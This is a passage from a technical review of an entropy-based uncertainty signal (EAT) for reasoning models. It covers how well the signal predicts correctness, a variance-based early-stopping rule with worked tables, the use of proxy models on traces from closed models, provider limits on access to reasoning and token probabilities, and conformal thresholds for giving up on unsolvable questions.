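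Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested how well a model's uncertainty over the course of a reasoning trace predicts whether the trace will end in a correct answer. At every token, they computed the entropy and two other measures of uncertainty, both for the next token of the trace and for the model's final answer. They described each of the six resulting series by its average over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They trained simple classifiers on these 30 numbers from traces with known outcomes, then used them to make predictions for new traces.

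The best AUROC was 0.807, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The two small reasoning models in the study reached 0.786 and 0.727 on the same problems. Uncertainty was generally lower and fell more steeply in traces that ended in a correct answer, which agrees with the result from *ERR+* that average entropy falls more in successful traces.

In a comparison that bears directly on EAT, the study found that the entropy of the model's next step was more informative than the entropy of its eventual answer. On GSM8K, classifiers that used only the entropy of the answer, tracked over the trace, had an AUROC of 0.613 for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.657 for Qwen3-0.6B. With the entropy of the trace's own tokens, the figures were 0.703 and 0.723.

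Grünefeld and colleagues tracked the entropy of the answer over the trace, which is similar to taking a series of EAT readings. However, they averaged over all the tokens of the model's final answer, so they could do this only after the model had finished, while EAT doesn't require knowing the answer. Their results suggest that even a full series of answer readings separates correct answers from wrong ones only moderately well in small reasoning models.

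The classifiers could also make predictions from unfinished traces, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens. However, models without reasoning training often write only a few hundred tokens in total, so 300 tokens may cover most of their trace. The classifiers did much worse for some models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, with an AUROC of only 0.519 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.550 for Llama-3.2-1B. All five models were small, at 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike EAT, the classifiers needed labelled examples.

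Other studies found the same advantage without training a classifier on the shape of the trace. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested three vision-language reasoning models on three benchmarks. Entropy averaged over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine model-benchmark pairs, but entropy over the answer alone had no consistent relation to correctness. In Singal's study, average trace entropy for the Thinking version of Qwen had an AUROC of 0.647 on the object questions, where answer entropy was at chance, and 0.764 on HallusionBench.

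The content of a trace's steps can be informative, as well as its average entropy. Feng and colleagues had another model divide each trace into steps and mark the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models they studied. When they generated 64 traces per question and kept the one with the smallest share, accuracy on AIME 2025 improved by up to 10%. Accuracy also improved when they removed the failed attempts from wrong traces and let the model continue, which suggests that a failed attempt can influence the answer long after the model has abandoned it.

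Whole-trace measures also miss some errors. In Singal's test on object questions, 11 of the 34 wrong "yes" answers followed traces with lower entropy than the median trace for a correct "yes". The model produced these wrong answers quickly and with little uncertainty at any stage, so no summary of its uncertainty during the trace would have detected them.

### Calibration and what one reading can certify

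To use EAT as a probability of being right, one has to calibrate it. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

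Welch and colleagues calculated this error for the probability of the whole answer, and reasoning made it worse in most cases. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, it rose from 0.047 to 0.200. For the Thinking version of Qwen on MMMU-Pro-Vision, it was 0.433, and the model was right only 56.6% of the time. An error that large would be expected if the model gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. Yet the same probabilities had a rejection ratio of 0.357, so they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, which shows that tiny differences between probabilities near 1 can be informative even when the probabilities are much too high.

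One can correct such inflation with labelled questions. The simplest way is to group past answers by their EAT and use the share of correct answers in each group as the probability that a new answer with an EAT in the same range is correct. This works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, because the share of correct answers at a given EAT depends on how often the model is right overall.

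Suppose 95% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong answers have low entropy. We can then use Bayes' rule and the model's overall accuracy to calculate the chance that a low-entropy answer is correct.

| Share of all answers that are correct | Correct, given a low reading | Correct, given a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 53% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% |

A low EAT reading raises the probability that an answer is correct by only 3 percentage points on the easier set of questions and 11 on the harder one. A high reading lowers it much more, because correct answers rarely have one. A user who calibrated EAT on the easier questions and applied it to the harder ones would expect 93% of the answers with low readings to be correct, but only 61% would be.

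High entropy is therefore more useful than low entropy for judging an answer. If the prefix removes uncertainty about wording, high entropy at the end of a trace shows that the model would give different answers from the same reasoning, which is a good reason to let it continue or to check the result. Low entropy shows only that more rollouts from that trace would probably start the same way. A user needs other evidence that the answer is correct, such as agreement between fresh traces, a separate check of the working, or the model's accuracy on similar questions.

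## Stopping the reasoning when the reading settles

Stopping a model early requires only a sign that more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, so EAT does not need to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On questions the model solves, EAT falls and then steadies at about the point where Pass@1 levels off. Wang and colleagues based their stopping rule on this pattern, ending the reasoning once recent EAT readings have almost stopped varying.

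### Why the rule uses stability instead of a low value

EAT can settle at different levels for reasons unrelated to the answer. Uncertainty about the opening word alone can keep it at 0.69 nats, in which case a simpler rule that stops once EAT falls below a fixed level, such as 0.1 nats, would never trigger. EAT's maximum also depends on the tokenizer. Using the variance of the readings avoids part of this problem, because the variance falls towards zero whether EAT settles at 0.05 or 0.69 nats.

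The variance still depends on the scale of the readings. Doubling every reading would quadruple the variance, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. *Conformal Thinking* makes a similar point, that any rule replacing a token limit with an uncertainty threshold still leaves the user with a setting to choose, and the new setting can be harder to choose because its values have no obvious meaning. *interwhen* tested stopping on low entropy with eight thresholds between 0.2 and 0.0001, and often none of them saved more than a tiny fraction of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

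### The rule step by step

The rule has three settings: a weight α between 0 and 1, a variance threshold δ and a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. The variance starts at zero, and the software then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a paragraph, and the software takes a reading xₙ, where n is the number of readings so far.
2. The software updates the moving mean: Mₙ = (1 − α) Mₙ₋₁ + α xₙ
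3. It updates the moving variance: Vₙ = (1 − α) Vₙ₋₁ + α (xₙ − Mₙ)²
4. It corrects the variance for its zero start: V̂ₙ = Vₙ / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)
5. If V̂ₙ is below δ, it inserts the end-of-reasoning token and the model answers. If not, the model writes another paragraph.

The loop also ends if the model closes the trace itself or reaches the token limit.

Both averages give the most weight to recent readings. With α = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The software needs to store only two numbers.

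The correction in step 4 matters mainly at the start. After one reading with α = 0.2, the variance is 20% data and 80% the zero it started from, so it is much too small. After n readings the data have a total weight of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and dividing by this weight gives a proper average. The weight is 0.67 after five readings and 0.996 after 25, when the correction makes almost no difference.

Even a corrected variance is unreliable when it is computed from only two or three readings. When Hosseini and colleagues compared EAT with their own method, they did not let EAT stop the model during the first 25 steps, a warm-up they took from the original paper.

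### A worked run

The table shows eight readings with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.14. The mean starts at the first reading, and a warm-up prevents stopping before the fourth reading.

| Reading | EAT | Moving mean | Variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.880 | 0.046 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.744 | 0.096 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.615 | 0.130 | 0.220 |
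| 5 | 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.138 | 0.205 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.430 | 0.132 | 0.179 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.364 | 0.120 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0.105 | 0.126 |

At the second reading, for example, the mean is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.88. The reading is 0.48 below the mean, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.046, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.128. Without the warm-up, the software would have stopped at the first reading, where the variance is zero because there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

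EAT reaches its final value of 0.10 at the fourth reading, where the corrected variance also peaks. The mean is still 0.615 and takes several more readings to fall, so each new reading of 0.10 is still far from the mean. The corrected variance falls below 0.14 only at the eighth reading, the fifth in a row at 0.10.

This delay protects against stopping when the reading settles only briefly. If the eighth reading had jumped back to 1.00, the corrected variance would have risen to 0.177 and the model would have kept reasoning.

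It also uses extra tokens. The example above uses an unrealistically high threshold of 0.14 to keep the table short. Wang and colleagues used 0.001 in a trial on Claude 3.7. With that threshold and α = 0.2, the run above would continue until the 31st reading even if EAT stayed at exactly 0.10 after reaching that value. At 50 tokens per paragraph, the model would write about 1,350 tokens after EAT reached 0.10.

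### Steady but high, and steady but wrong

The software never compares the mean with anything. Adding 1.00 to every reading in the table would raise every mean by 1.00 and leave both variance columns unchanged. The model would still stop at the eighth reading, but with an EAT of 1.10 nats, the entropy of three equally likely tokens.

Such a stop may be harmless, because the three tokens could be three ways of opening the same answer. A rule based on level would fail in that case. With an answer prefix, though, the tokens more likely begin three different answers, and then the user gets the right one about a third of the time at best. Stopping might still be reasonable if the model has been stuck for a long time, but another paragraph of reasoning could have resolved the question.

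Wang and colleagues show high, unsteady curves for the MATH-500 questions that the model failed, so the variance stays high and the model keeps reasoning. A steady high reading therefore seems less common than an unsteady one, at least in those examples.

The reading can also settle at a low value too soon. In one example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) had Qwen3-32B work out a person's age ten years from now. They interrupted the reasoning at seven points and asked for the answer each time. The correct answer was 109.

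| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first two answers agree and are both wrong. The later answers are a bigger problem for EAT, because Qwen models write one digit per token and every answer from 256 tokens onwards starts with 1. If the model was also confident of that first digit, EAT would have been low and steady while the answer was still changing from 112 to 119 to 109. The whole trace is only about a thousand tokens, so a 25-reading warm-up might have prevented stopping too early here, but the same mistake could happen later in a longer trace.

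In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues criticise rules that stop when the answer is stable, because they can't distinguish a solved question from a hopelessly difficult one. They list EAT among the methods that stop on confidence instead, but the variance rule is open to the same criticism because entropy can also stay steady at a high value. Requiring the mean to be low as well would fix this, but it would bring back a fixed threshold.

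### How Wang and colleagues tested the rule

The main experiments use the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The questions come from MATH-500, AIME 2025 and both versions of GPQA-Diamond. To save compute, Wang and colleagues often took the readings with a different, smaller model. They included the answer prefix throughout.

For each question, the model wrote one trace of up to 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues had both EAT and Pass@1 (Avg@128) for every paragraph break, so they could find where any threshold would have stopped the model and look up Pass@1 there without running the model again.

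According to *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, replay leads to the same stopping decisions as a live run if the text, sampling settings and measurements are the same and the method does not alter the trace. EAT meets the last condition because the software deletes the tokens it adds. A new live run could still turn out differently because the model might write a different trace.

Wang and colleagues tried forty values of δ, all powers of two, and applied each one to every question in a set. Each value gives one point on a graph of average Pass@1 against total tokens. For comparison, they plotted forty fixed limits, from 250 to 10,000 tokens in steps of 250. Under a fixed limit, the model reasons until it finishes or reaches the limit.

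### How many tokens the rule saves

On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the variance rule matched the accuracy of a fixed limit with 12–22% fewer tokens. The first version of the paper gave the range as 13–21%. The rule also saved tokens on GPQA-Diamond, but for that benchmark Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that the model eventually solved.

The variance rule saves tokens by stopping at a different point for each question. Suppose a model settles on the right answer to an easy question after 1,000 tokens but continues to 4,000, and needs 7,000 tokens for a hard one. A fixed limit has to be at least 7,000 to get both right, so the total is 4,000 + 7,000 = 11,000. If the variance rule stops 500 tokens after the model settles on each answer, the total is 1,500 + 7,500 = 9,000, which is 18% less even though the rule uses 500 more tokens on the hard question.

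Early exit saves more tokens when the model overthinks more. Llama-70B gained less than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, even though it is almost nine times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that the Qwen3 model writes more tokens per question, which gives it a higher Pass@1 but also means it continues for longer after its answer has stopped improving. The smaller saving on Llama-70B therefore does not mean that EAT is less informative for that model. Wang and colleagues also expect early exit to become less useful if developers train future models to stop at the right time.

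The savings are well below 41–52%, the share of tokens that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found after a trial answer first matched the final one. That study used other models and measured savings against full reasoning, while the baseline here is a fixed limit, which already removes some of the surplus. The moving variance also responds with a delay, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

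### The choice of α

The weight α sets how quickly old readings lose their influence. Once EAT has settled and the mean has caught up, each new reading multiplies the variance by 1 − α. For the five weights that Wang and colleagues tested, the table gives roughly how many readings the variance takes to fall to a hundredth of its value, ignoring the correction for the zero start.

| α | Readings for a hundredfold fall |
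|---|---|
| 0.01 | 458 |
| 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues ran all five on MATH-500 with the three reasoning models and compared the areas under the curves of accuracy against tokens. Weights of about 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most cases, and the rule remained effective at 0.4. At 0.01 the area was smaller because the software stopped too late. This delay is unsurprising because a trace of 10,000 tokens with 50 tokens per paragraph has only 200 readings. A higher δ can make up for some of the delay, but the software then tolerates more variation in recent readings.

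A large α has the opposite weakness. At 0.4, the last three readings have 78% of the weight, so three similar values in a row can be almost enough to stop the model. This did little harm on MATH-500, but it might do more on questions where the model pauses at a wrong answer before correcting itself.

### What the experiments leave open

Wang and colleagues varied δ on the same questions they used to measure the savings. The comparison with a fixed limit is still fair, because they varied that limit in the same way. *Conformal Thinking* accepts such a sweep for comparing signals but points out that a real system needs one setting, chosen before the questions arrive. The 12–22% is therefore what a user could save with a well-chosen threshold, and a poorly chosen one could save less or lower accuracy.

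Other researchers later tested EAT with the threshold fixed in advance. Hosseini and colleagues chose among four values of δ, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹, using 20 AIME questions. Oh and Lee chose the settings for all their baselines on validation data before running the test, and EAT did slightly worse than a fixed limit in their simulated shop.

Having only one trace per question matters most for AIME 2025, which has just 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a few very long traces can account for much of the token total. The 128 rollouts remove most of the randomness in the answers but none in the traces. Both methods were applied to the same traces, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either result alone, but several traces per question would show how much the savings vary. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* averages three runs on its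 two smallest question sets, AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, for which a single run is least reliable.

The reported accuracy is unchanged only relative to a model that has to stop at the 10,000-token limit. Wang and colleagues note that a model still failing a question at that point might solve it with more reasoning.

An unchanged average can also hide changes on individual questions. Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but gets it wrong when stopped early. Early stopping can also gain questions by stopping the model before it abandons a correct answer. If a rule loses 4% of the questions and gains another 4%, average accuracy stays the same, but users who asked the lost questions are worse off.

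The main comparison is with a fixed limit, which is harder to beat than full reasoning, the only baseline in many studies of early exit. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that a fixed limit chosen on separate questions saved 20.5% of the tokens that full reasoning used. A rule they trained on provisional answers saved 22.7% under the same cap on lost questions. A saving of 12–22% over a fixed limit is therefore a stronger result than the same percentage saved over full reasoning.

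But the advantage of adaptive stopping varied widely between tasks in their study. With Qwen3-32B, the trained rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed limit on the word problems of GSM8K, but 14.3 points less on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. EAT is a different rule with the same trade-off, since it adapts to each question but can misjudge some. Savings measured on two sets of mathematics problems may not carry over to other kinds of question, and comparing EAT with a fixed limit does not show how it compares with other adaptive rules.

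## What a reading costs, and how a second model can take it

Stopping early saves compute only if the readings use less than generating the skipped tokens would. Each reading takes about as much compute as generating one token, so this is rarely an obstacle. Access is a bigger problem, because companies that keep their models' weights private rarely give users the probabilities needed to compute the entropy. A second, smaller model can take the readings from the text of the trace alone, but the companies behind the main closed models now withhold that text too.

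### Why a reading costs about one token

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the layer uses again when it processes later tokens. The software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model processes only the newest token and uses the cache for the earlier ones.

At the time of a reading, the cache already covers the question and the trace. The ending and the prefix are known in advance, so the model can process them in a single pass, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token. A long trace slows this pass, but it also slows the pass for each ordinary generated token.

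Without the cache, the model would process 100 + 200 + … + 10,000 = 505,000 tokens to take 100 readings spaced evenly over a 10,000-token trace, about fifty times the length of the trace. The cache reduces this to fewer than 1,000 extra tokens, as long as the ending and prefix together add fewer than ten tokens per reading.

### The cost over a whole trace

Wang and colleagues timed a reading, including the prefix, at under 0.1 seconds with 8,000 tokens of context. A single rollout took more than 50 times as long, and its time varied with the length of the answer. They ran the rollouts with Hugging Face's general-purpose software. Software built for serving many requests would generate them faster, so the ratio could be smaller in practice.

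The table compares how much compute different checks take when each is made every 100 tokens over a 10,000-token trace. A reading counts as one generated token and a rollout as 50.

| Check | Extra cost, in generated tokens | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| One EAT reading | 100 | 1% |
| Likelihood of a five-token answer | 500 | 5% |
| One rollout | 5,000 | 50% |
| 32 rollouts | 160,000 | 1,600% |

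A GPU can generate many rollouts in parallel, which shortens the wait in the last row but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Taking a reading after every paragraph of about 50 tokens would double EAT's overhead to 2%, still far below the 12–22% that the stopping rule saved.

Wang and colleagues checked this for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. They added one token to the total for every reading and plotted accuracy against tokens again. EAT still used tokens more efficiently than a fixed limit.

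### What the serving software has to support

People who run an open model themselves can take readings directly if their software can accept an unfinished trace with an ending inserted, return next-token probabilities, and reuse the cached trace without keeping the added tokens. One way is to send each reading as a separate request for a single token, on a server that reuses the cache for the beginning the requests share.

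Some systems return probabilities for only part of the output. NVIDIA's *troubleshooting tool calls*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, describes a way to request token probabilities from several families of reasoning models, including Kimi K2, but this method returns them only for the answer, not the reasoning. This affects EAT less than it affects measures of entropy inside the trace, because EAT needs only the probabilities at the start of the answer.

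Wang and colleagues point out that a model with more than 500 billion parameters runs across several machines, and that it can be difficult to add a component to such a system. This is a reason to use a second model even when the first model's probabilities are available.

### Readings from a second model

A proxy model is a second model that reads the trace and computes the entropy in place of the reasoning model that wrote it. As the reasoning model writes, the software passes the question and each new piece of the trace to the proxy, then applies the usual stopping rule to the proxy's readings. When the rule ends the reasoning, the reasoning model still writes the answer.

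The proxy starts with no cache of the trace, so it has to read every token once. It can process the tokens in each new piece in parallel. A small proxy adds little to the total compute, because compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can read a trace with about 2% of the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write it.

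Wang and colleagues tested this combination, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to decide when to stop DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Stopping on the small model's readings matched the accuracy of a fixed limit with fewer tokens, though the saving was modest. They took readings with three models, but Llama-70B wasn't one of them, so the results don't show whether its own readings would have saved more, or how much more.

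Wang and colleagues came closer to answering this with a test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, they stopped the model using its own readings, those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, or those of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Stopping with any of the three used tokens more efficiently than a fixed limit did. In this case, at least, early stopping did not require access to the reasoning model's own probabilities.

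### The trial on Claude 3.7

The proxy method matters most for closed models. Wang and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full reasoning to users. They ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on their own hardware to read Claude's traces for the first eight questions of AIME 2025.

The rule stopped Claude early on every question Claude could solve except the seventh, saving at least a minute each time. The readings did not slow Claude down, because the software could compute each one while waiting for more text. The proxy needed far less time for a reading than Claude's service took to deliver the roughly 100 tokens between readings.

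Each question cost $20–30 to evaluate because the researchers had Claude answer from many unfinished traces to test whether it could have stopped there safely. Most users would not face this cost. It limited the trial to eight questions, with one answer generated at each point instead of 128. The trial shows that the method works technically on a closed model, but it included too few questions to measure the effect on accuracy.

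### Whose uncertainty the proxy measures

If p is the reasoning model's next-token distribution and q is the proxy's, the software computes H(q) instead of H(p). H(q) measures the proxy's uncertainty about the answer, given the text. The two entropies can match even when the models predict different answers. If the reasoning model assigns probability 1 to 12 and the proxy assigns probability 1 to 9, both entropies are zero.

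Such a disagreement is harmless in itself, because the user gets the reasoning model's answer. Early stopping depends on the two models settling at about the same time. This is likely when the trace includes its conclusions, because a proxy can follow a written solution to a problem it could never have solved. Welch and colleagues found that mentions of the answer weaken entropy as a sign of correctness, but these mentions help a proxy because any model can read them.

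The proxy's readings can settle too late if the trace skips steps that only the larger model can do without writing them out. If a trace has reduced a problem to the integral of x² + 1 from 0 to 3, a large model might put nearly all its probability on the answer, 12, while a small one splits its probability equally among 12, 9 and 30, an entropy of 1.10 nats. If the proxy's readings keep changing until the trace states the result, the delay wastes tokens but doesn't lower accuracy.

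Settling too early is worse, because the software could stop the reasoning before the model has finished. A weak proxy's readings might become steady at the first number in the trace that looks like an answer, even though the model that wrote the trace would go on to check the calculation and find a mistake. The readings could also be steady from the start if the proxy gives a high probability to its own wrong guess, with little change as the trace grows.

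The two models' tokenizers also differ, so a Qwen-based proxy can miss uncertainty between the answers 12 and 17 that a reading from Llama-70B itself would show.

No proxy can detect uncertainty that never appears in the text. The reasoning model's cache can hold unwritten information that affects its answer, and a second model has to build its own cache from the words alone. Wang and colleagues plotted readings from several models on the same traces but did not report how well a proxy's readings correlate with the reasoning model's own. Comparing the two on open models would show how often they differ.

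### Which closed models still show their reasoning

The proxy method needs the full trace, and by late 2026 none of the four main American providers returned it for its current models. Anthropic no longer offers Claude 3.7 Sonnet either, having retired it on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*.

Even in 2025, Claude 3.7 was unusual among closed models in exposing its full reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues called it the only one that did, but Box's *xai grok 3 mini beta model card* describes the raw traces of Grok 3 Mini, released that April, as accessible too. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but the next generation, Claude 4, returned a summary. Customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 had to ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

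Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the user asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, because several of the models may refuse.

The other providers have similar policies. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2, but offers summaries. Google returns only summaries for Gemini, although it charges for the full reasoning. According to SpaceXSI's guide *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 returns summaries and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which users can send back to the model but can't read.

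A proxy could instead read a summary of the trace, which several of these services deliver while the model is still reasoning. The entropy would then measure how predictable the answer is from another model's account of the trace. A summary that left out doubts and repeated checks would make the answer look settled too soon.

Even a good reading would be hard to act on, because the user also has to make the model answer from its reasoning so far. Claude needs an encrypted copy of its reasoning to resume it, and Anthropic sends that copy only at the end of each reasoning block, so a user who stops the stream mid-block has no copy of that block to send back. With OpenAI's models, a token limit can end the response before any answer appears, and the user still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI lets users send instructions while a response is running, so they could ask the model to finish, but this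 wouldn't force the reasoning to end as inserting an end-of-reasoning marker would.

### Which closed models give token probabilities

Direct readings are no easier to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Some got probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but the code they posted turned reasoning off, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models don't allow.

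Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. For Grok, the only evidence is a note in the programming library *grok_api 0.1.6* that the Grok 4.20 reasoning models silently ignore requests for probabilities.

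These limits apply to customers. The companies have both the traces and the probabilities, so they could use EAT inside their own services. Outside users can still apply it to open models, including some they don't run themselves. Cerebras, which hosts models for other companies, can return the raw reasoning of GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and of GLM 5.3 Flash. A proxy model can compute EAT from those traces, as Qwen3-4B did from Claude's.

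## Questions that never settle, and how a threshold is chosen

The variance rule saves tokens when EAT settles well before the model would have stopped on its own. On hard questions, EAT may never settle, or may settle only after the model has switched away from a correct answer. Later work adds a second threshold for giving up on such questions, and a way to choose both thresholds based on the error rate a user will accept.

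### Two failures on GPQA-Diamond

On some GPQA-Diamond questions, Pass@1 stays low however long the model reasons. Wang and colleagues found that EAT does not stabilise on these questions. Its variance never falls below the threshold, so the model uses all 10,000 tokens and still answers wrongly.

On other questions, Pass@1 declines as the model keeps reasoning, and EAT either never stabilises or stabilises only after the best stopping point. Stopping late does more harm here than on an unsolvable question, because it lowers accuracy as well as using tokens.

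Wang and colleagues excluded questions that never settle from their main GPQA-Diamond results, keeping only questions where Pass@1 (Avg@128) reached 0.8 by the end of the trace. When they included all the questions, EAT was no more efficient than a fixed token limit.

Unsolvable questions can easily cancel the variance rule's saving. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions. On these, the variance rule averages 4,000 tokens per question, and a fixed limit of 6,000 tokens averages 5,000, with the same accuracy. On the other 40, the model runs to 10,000 tokens under the variance rule and stops at 6,000 under the fixed limit.

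| Questions | Tokens with variance rule | Tokens with fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 solvable | 240,000 | 300,000 |
| 40 unsolvable | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| All 100 | 640,000 | 540,000 |

The variance rule saves 20% on the solvable questions but uses 19% more tokens overall.

A user can't filter new questions in this way without already knowing the answers. Unsolvable questions are also not rare. Dong and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models got 37–38% of GPQA-Diamond questions wrong even with full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, 40–66% of the tokens that a fixed limit saved came from questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Shortening those traces doesn't reduce accuracy, but a rule that stops reasoning only once the model settles misses much of this saving.

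### Whether the signal or the rule is at fault

Wang and colleagues attribute the wasted tokens to the policy of stopping only when a model is confident or stable, not to EAT as a measure of uncertainty. This defence is fair for unsolvable questions. If the model's answer keeps changing, a high, unsteady EAT is accurate, but the variance rule doesn't stop the reasoning until EAT settles. Wang and colleagues suggest also stopping when progress stalls, for example when the variance of EAT is falling too slowly.

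The defence doesn't apply to questions where accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best stopping point on those questions has no obvious relation to EAT, so a different rule based on the same EAT readings would probably miss it too.

These declines also occur at randomly chosen stopping points, so they are not just an effect of where a particular method stops. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* had the model answer eight times from each random point, and correctness sometimes fell at later points by more than the randomness of the answers could explain. This is a problem for methods that use binary search to find the shortest sufficient trace, because binary search works only if an answer stays correct once it has become correct.

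Trained methods also struggle to find a good stopping point on hard questions. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's internal activations to detect when the final answer first appears. On MATH-500, it typically stopped the model 6–7 tokens after that point, except when the answer came late in the trace. On GPQA, it typically stopped the model later, and much later when the answer had appeared early. Easy problems had a clear transition into overthinking, but the GPQA and AIME 2025 examples had no sharp transition.

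### A second threshold for giving up

In *Conformal Thinking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Wang and colleagues (a different group with the same lead researcher) add a threshold for giving up. They use a score that rises with the model's confidence. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so EAT has to be converted first, for example by taking its reciprocal. The reasoning ends at the first step t where

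sₜ ≥ λ₊ or sₜ ≤ λ₋

Here sₜ is the score, λ₊ is the upper threshold and λ₋ is the lower one. The model gives its answer when sₜ reaches λ₊, and the software abandons the question when sₜ reaches λ₋.

A constant lower threshold would work badly, because confidence often starts low even on questions the model goes on to solve. If the threshold were low enough to let those continue, it would end a trace only when confidence fell. A model stuck at middling confidence would still run to the token limit. The lower threshold therefore rises as the model uses tokens:

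λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − mB)))

In this formula, ω is the number of tokens so far and B is the total budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u, and c sets how steeply it rises. The threshold is halfway between l and u when the fraction of the budget used is m. The table uses a budget of 10,000 tokens with l = 0, u = 0.9, m = 0.5 and c = 0.001.

| Tokens so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
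|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

If a model's confidence stayed at 0.4, the software would stop the model after about 4,800 tokens and save the other 5,200. If its confidence had reached 0.7 by 6,000 tokens, the model could continue. Hosseini and colleagues' stopping rule also tests for unproductive reasoning.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of ill-posed questions, which are ambiguous or lack information. Its method stops the model when the wording of the trace contains enough signs of uncertainty. This can't work if the model reasons through an ill-posed question without expressing uncertainty. A lower threshold on confidence has the same weakness, because a model that becomes confident in a wrong answer will reach the upper threshold instead.

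### Two kinds of error

Each threshold can cause its own kind of error. A false positive occurs when the software stops at the upper threshold and the answer is wrong. *Conformal Thinking* defines the loss for one question as

ℓ₊ = 1[sₜ ≥ λ₊] × 1[fₜ ≠ y]

where fₜ is the model's answer at step t, y is the correct answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

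A false negative occurs when the software gives up on a question that the model can already answer or would have solved later. The loss is the share of the current and remaining steps, up to the last step T, at which the model's answer is correct:

ℓ₋ = 1[sₜ ≤ λ₋] × (1[fₜ = y] + … + 1[f_T = y]) / (T − t + 1)

Suppose there are ten steps and the software gives up at step 5. If the model would have been right only at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/6, or 0.33. If it would have been right from step 6 on, the loss is 5/6, or 0.83.

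The false-positive loss includes questions that the model would have got wrong even with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues count only questions that the model gets wrong because it stopped early, so a tolerance of 5% means different things in the two studies. On a hard benchmark, a 5% tolerance is much harder to meet with the false-positive loss.

### From an error tolerance to a threshold

The error rate at a confidence threshold can be much higher than the threshold implies. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested a rule that stops reasoning the first time the confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer at that point was wrong 44% of the time on average, and up to 69% on AIME questions.

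*Conformal Thinking* therefore asks the user for a tolerated error rate, ε, and finds the threshold from questions with known answers:

1. The model reasons through n validation questions, and the software records the score and the answer at every step.
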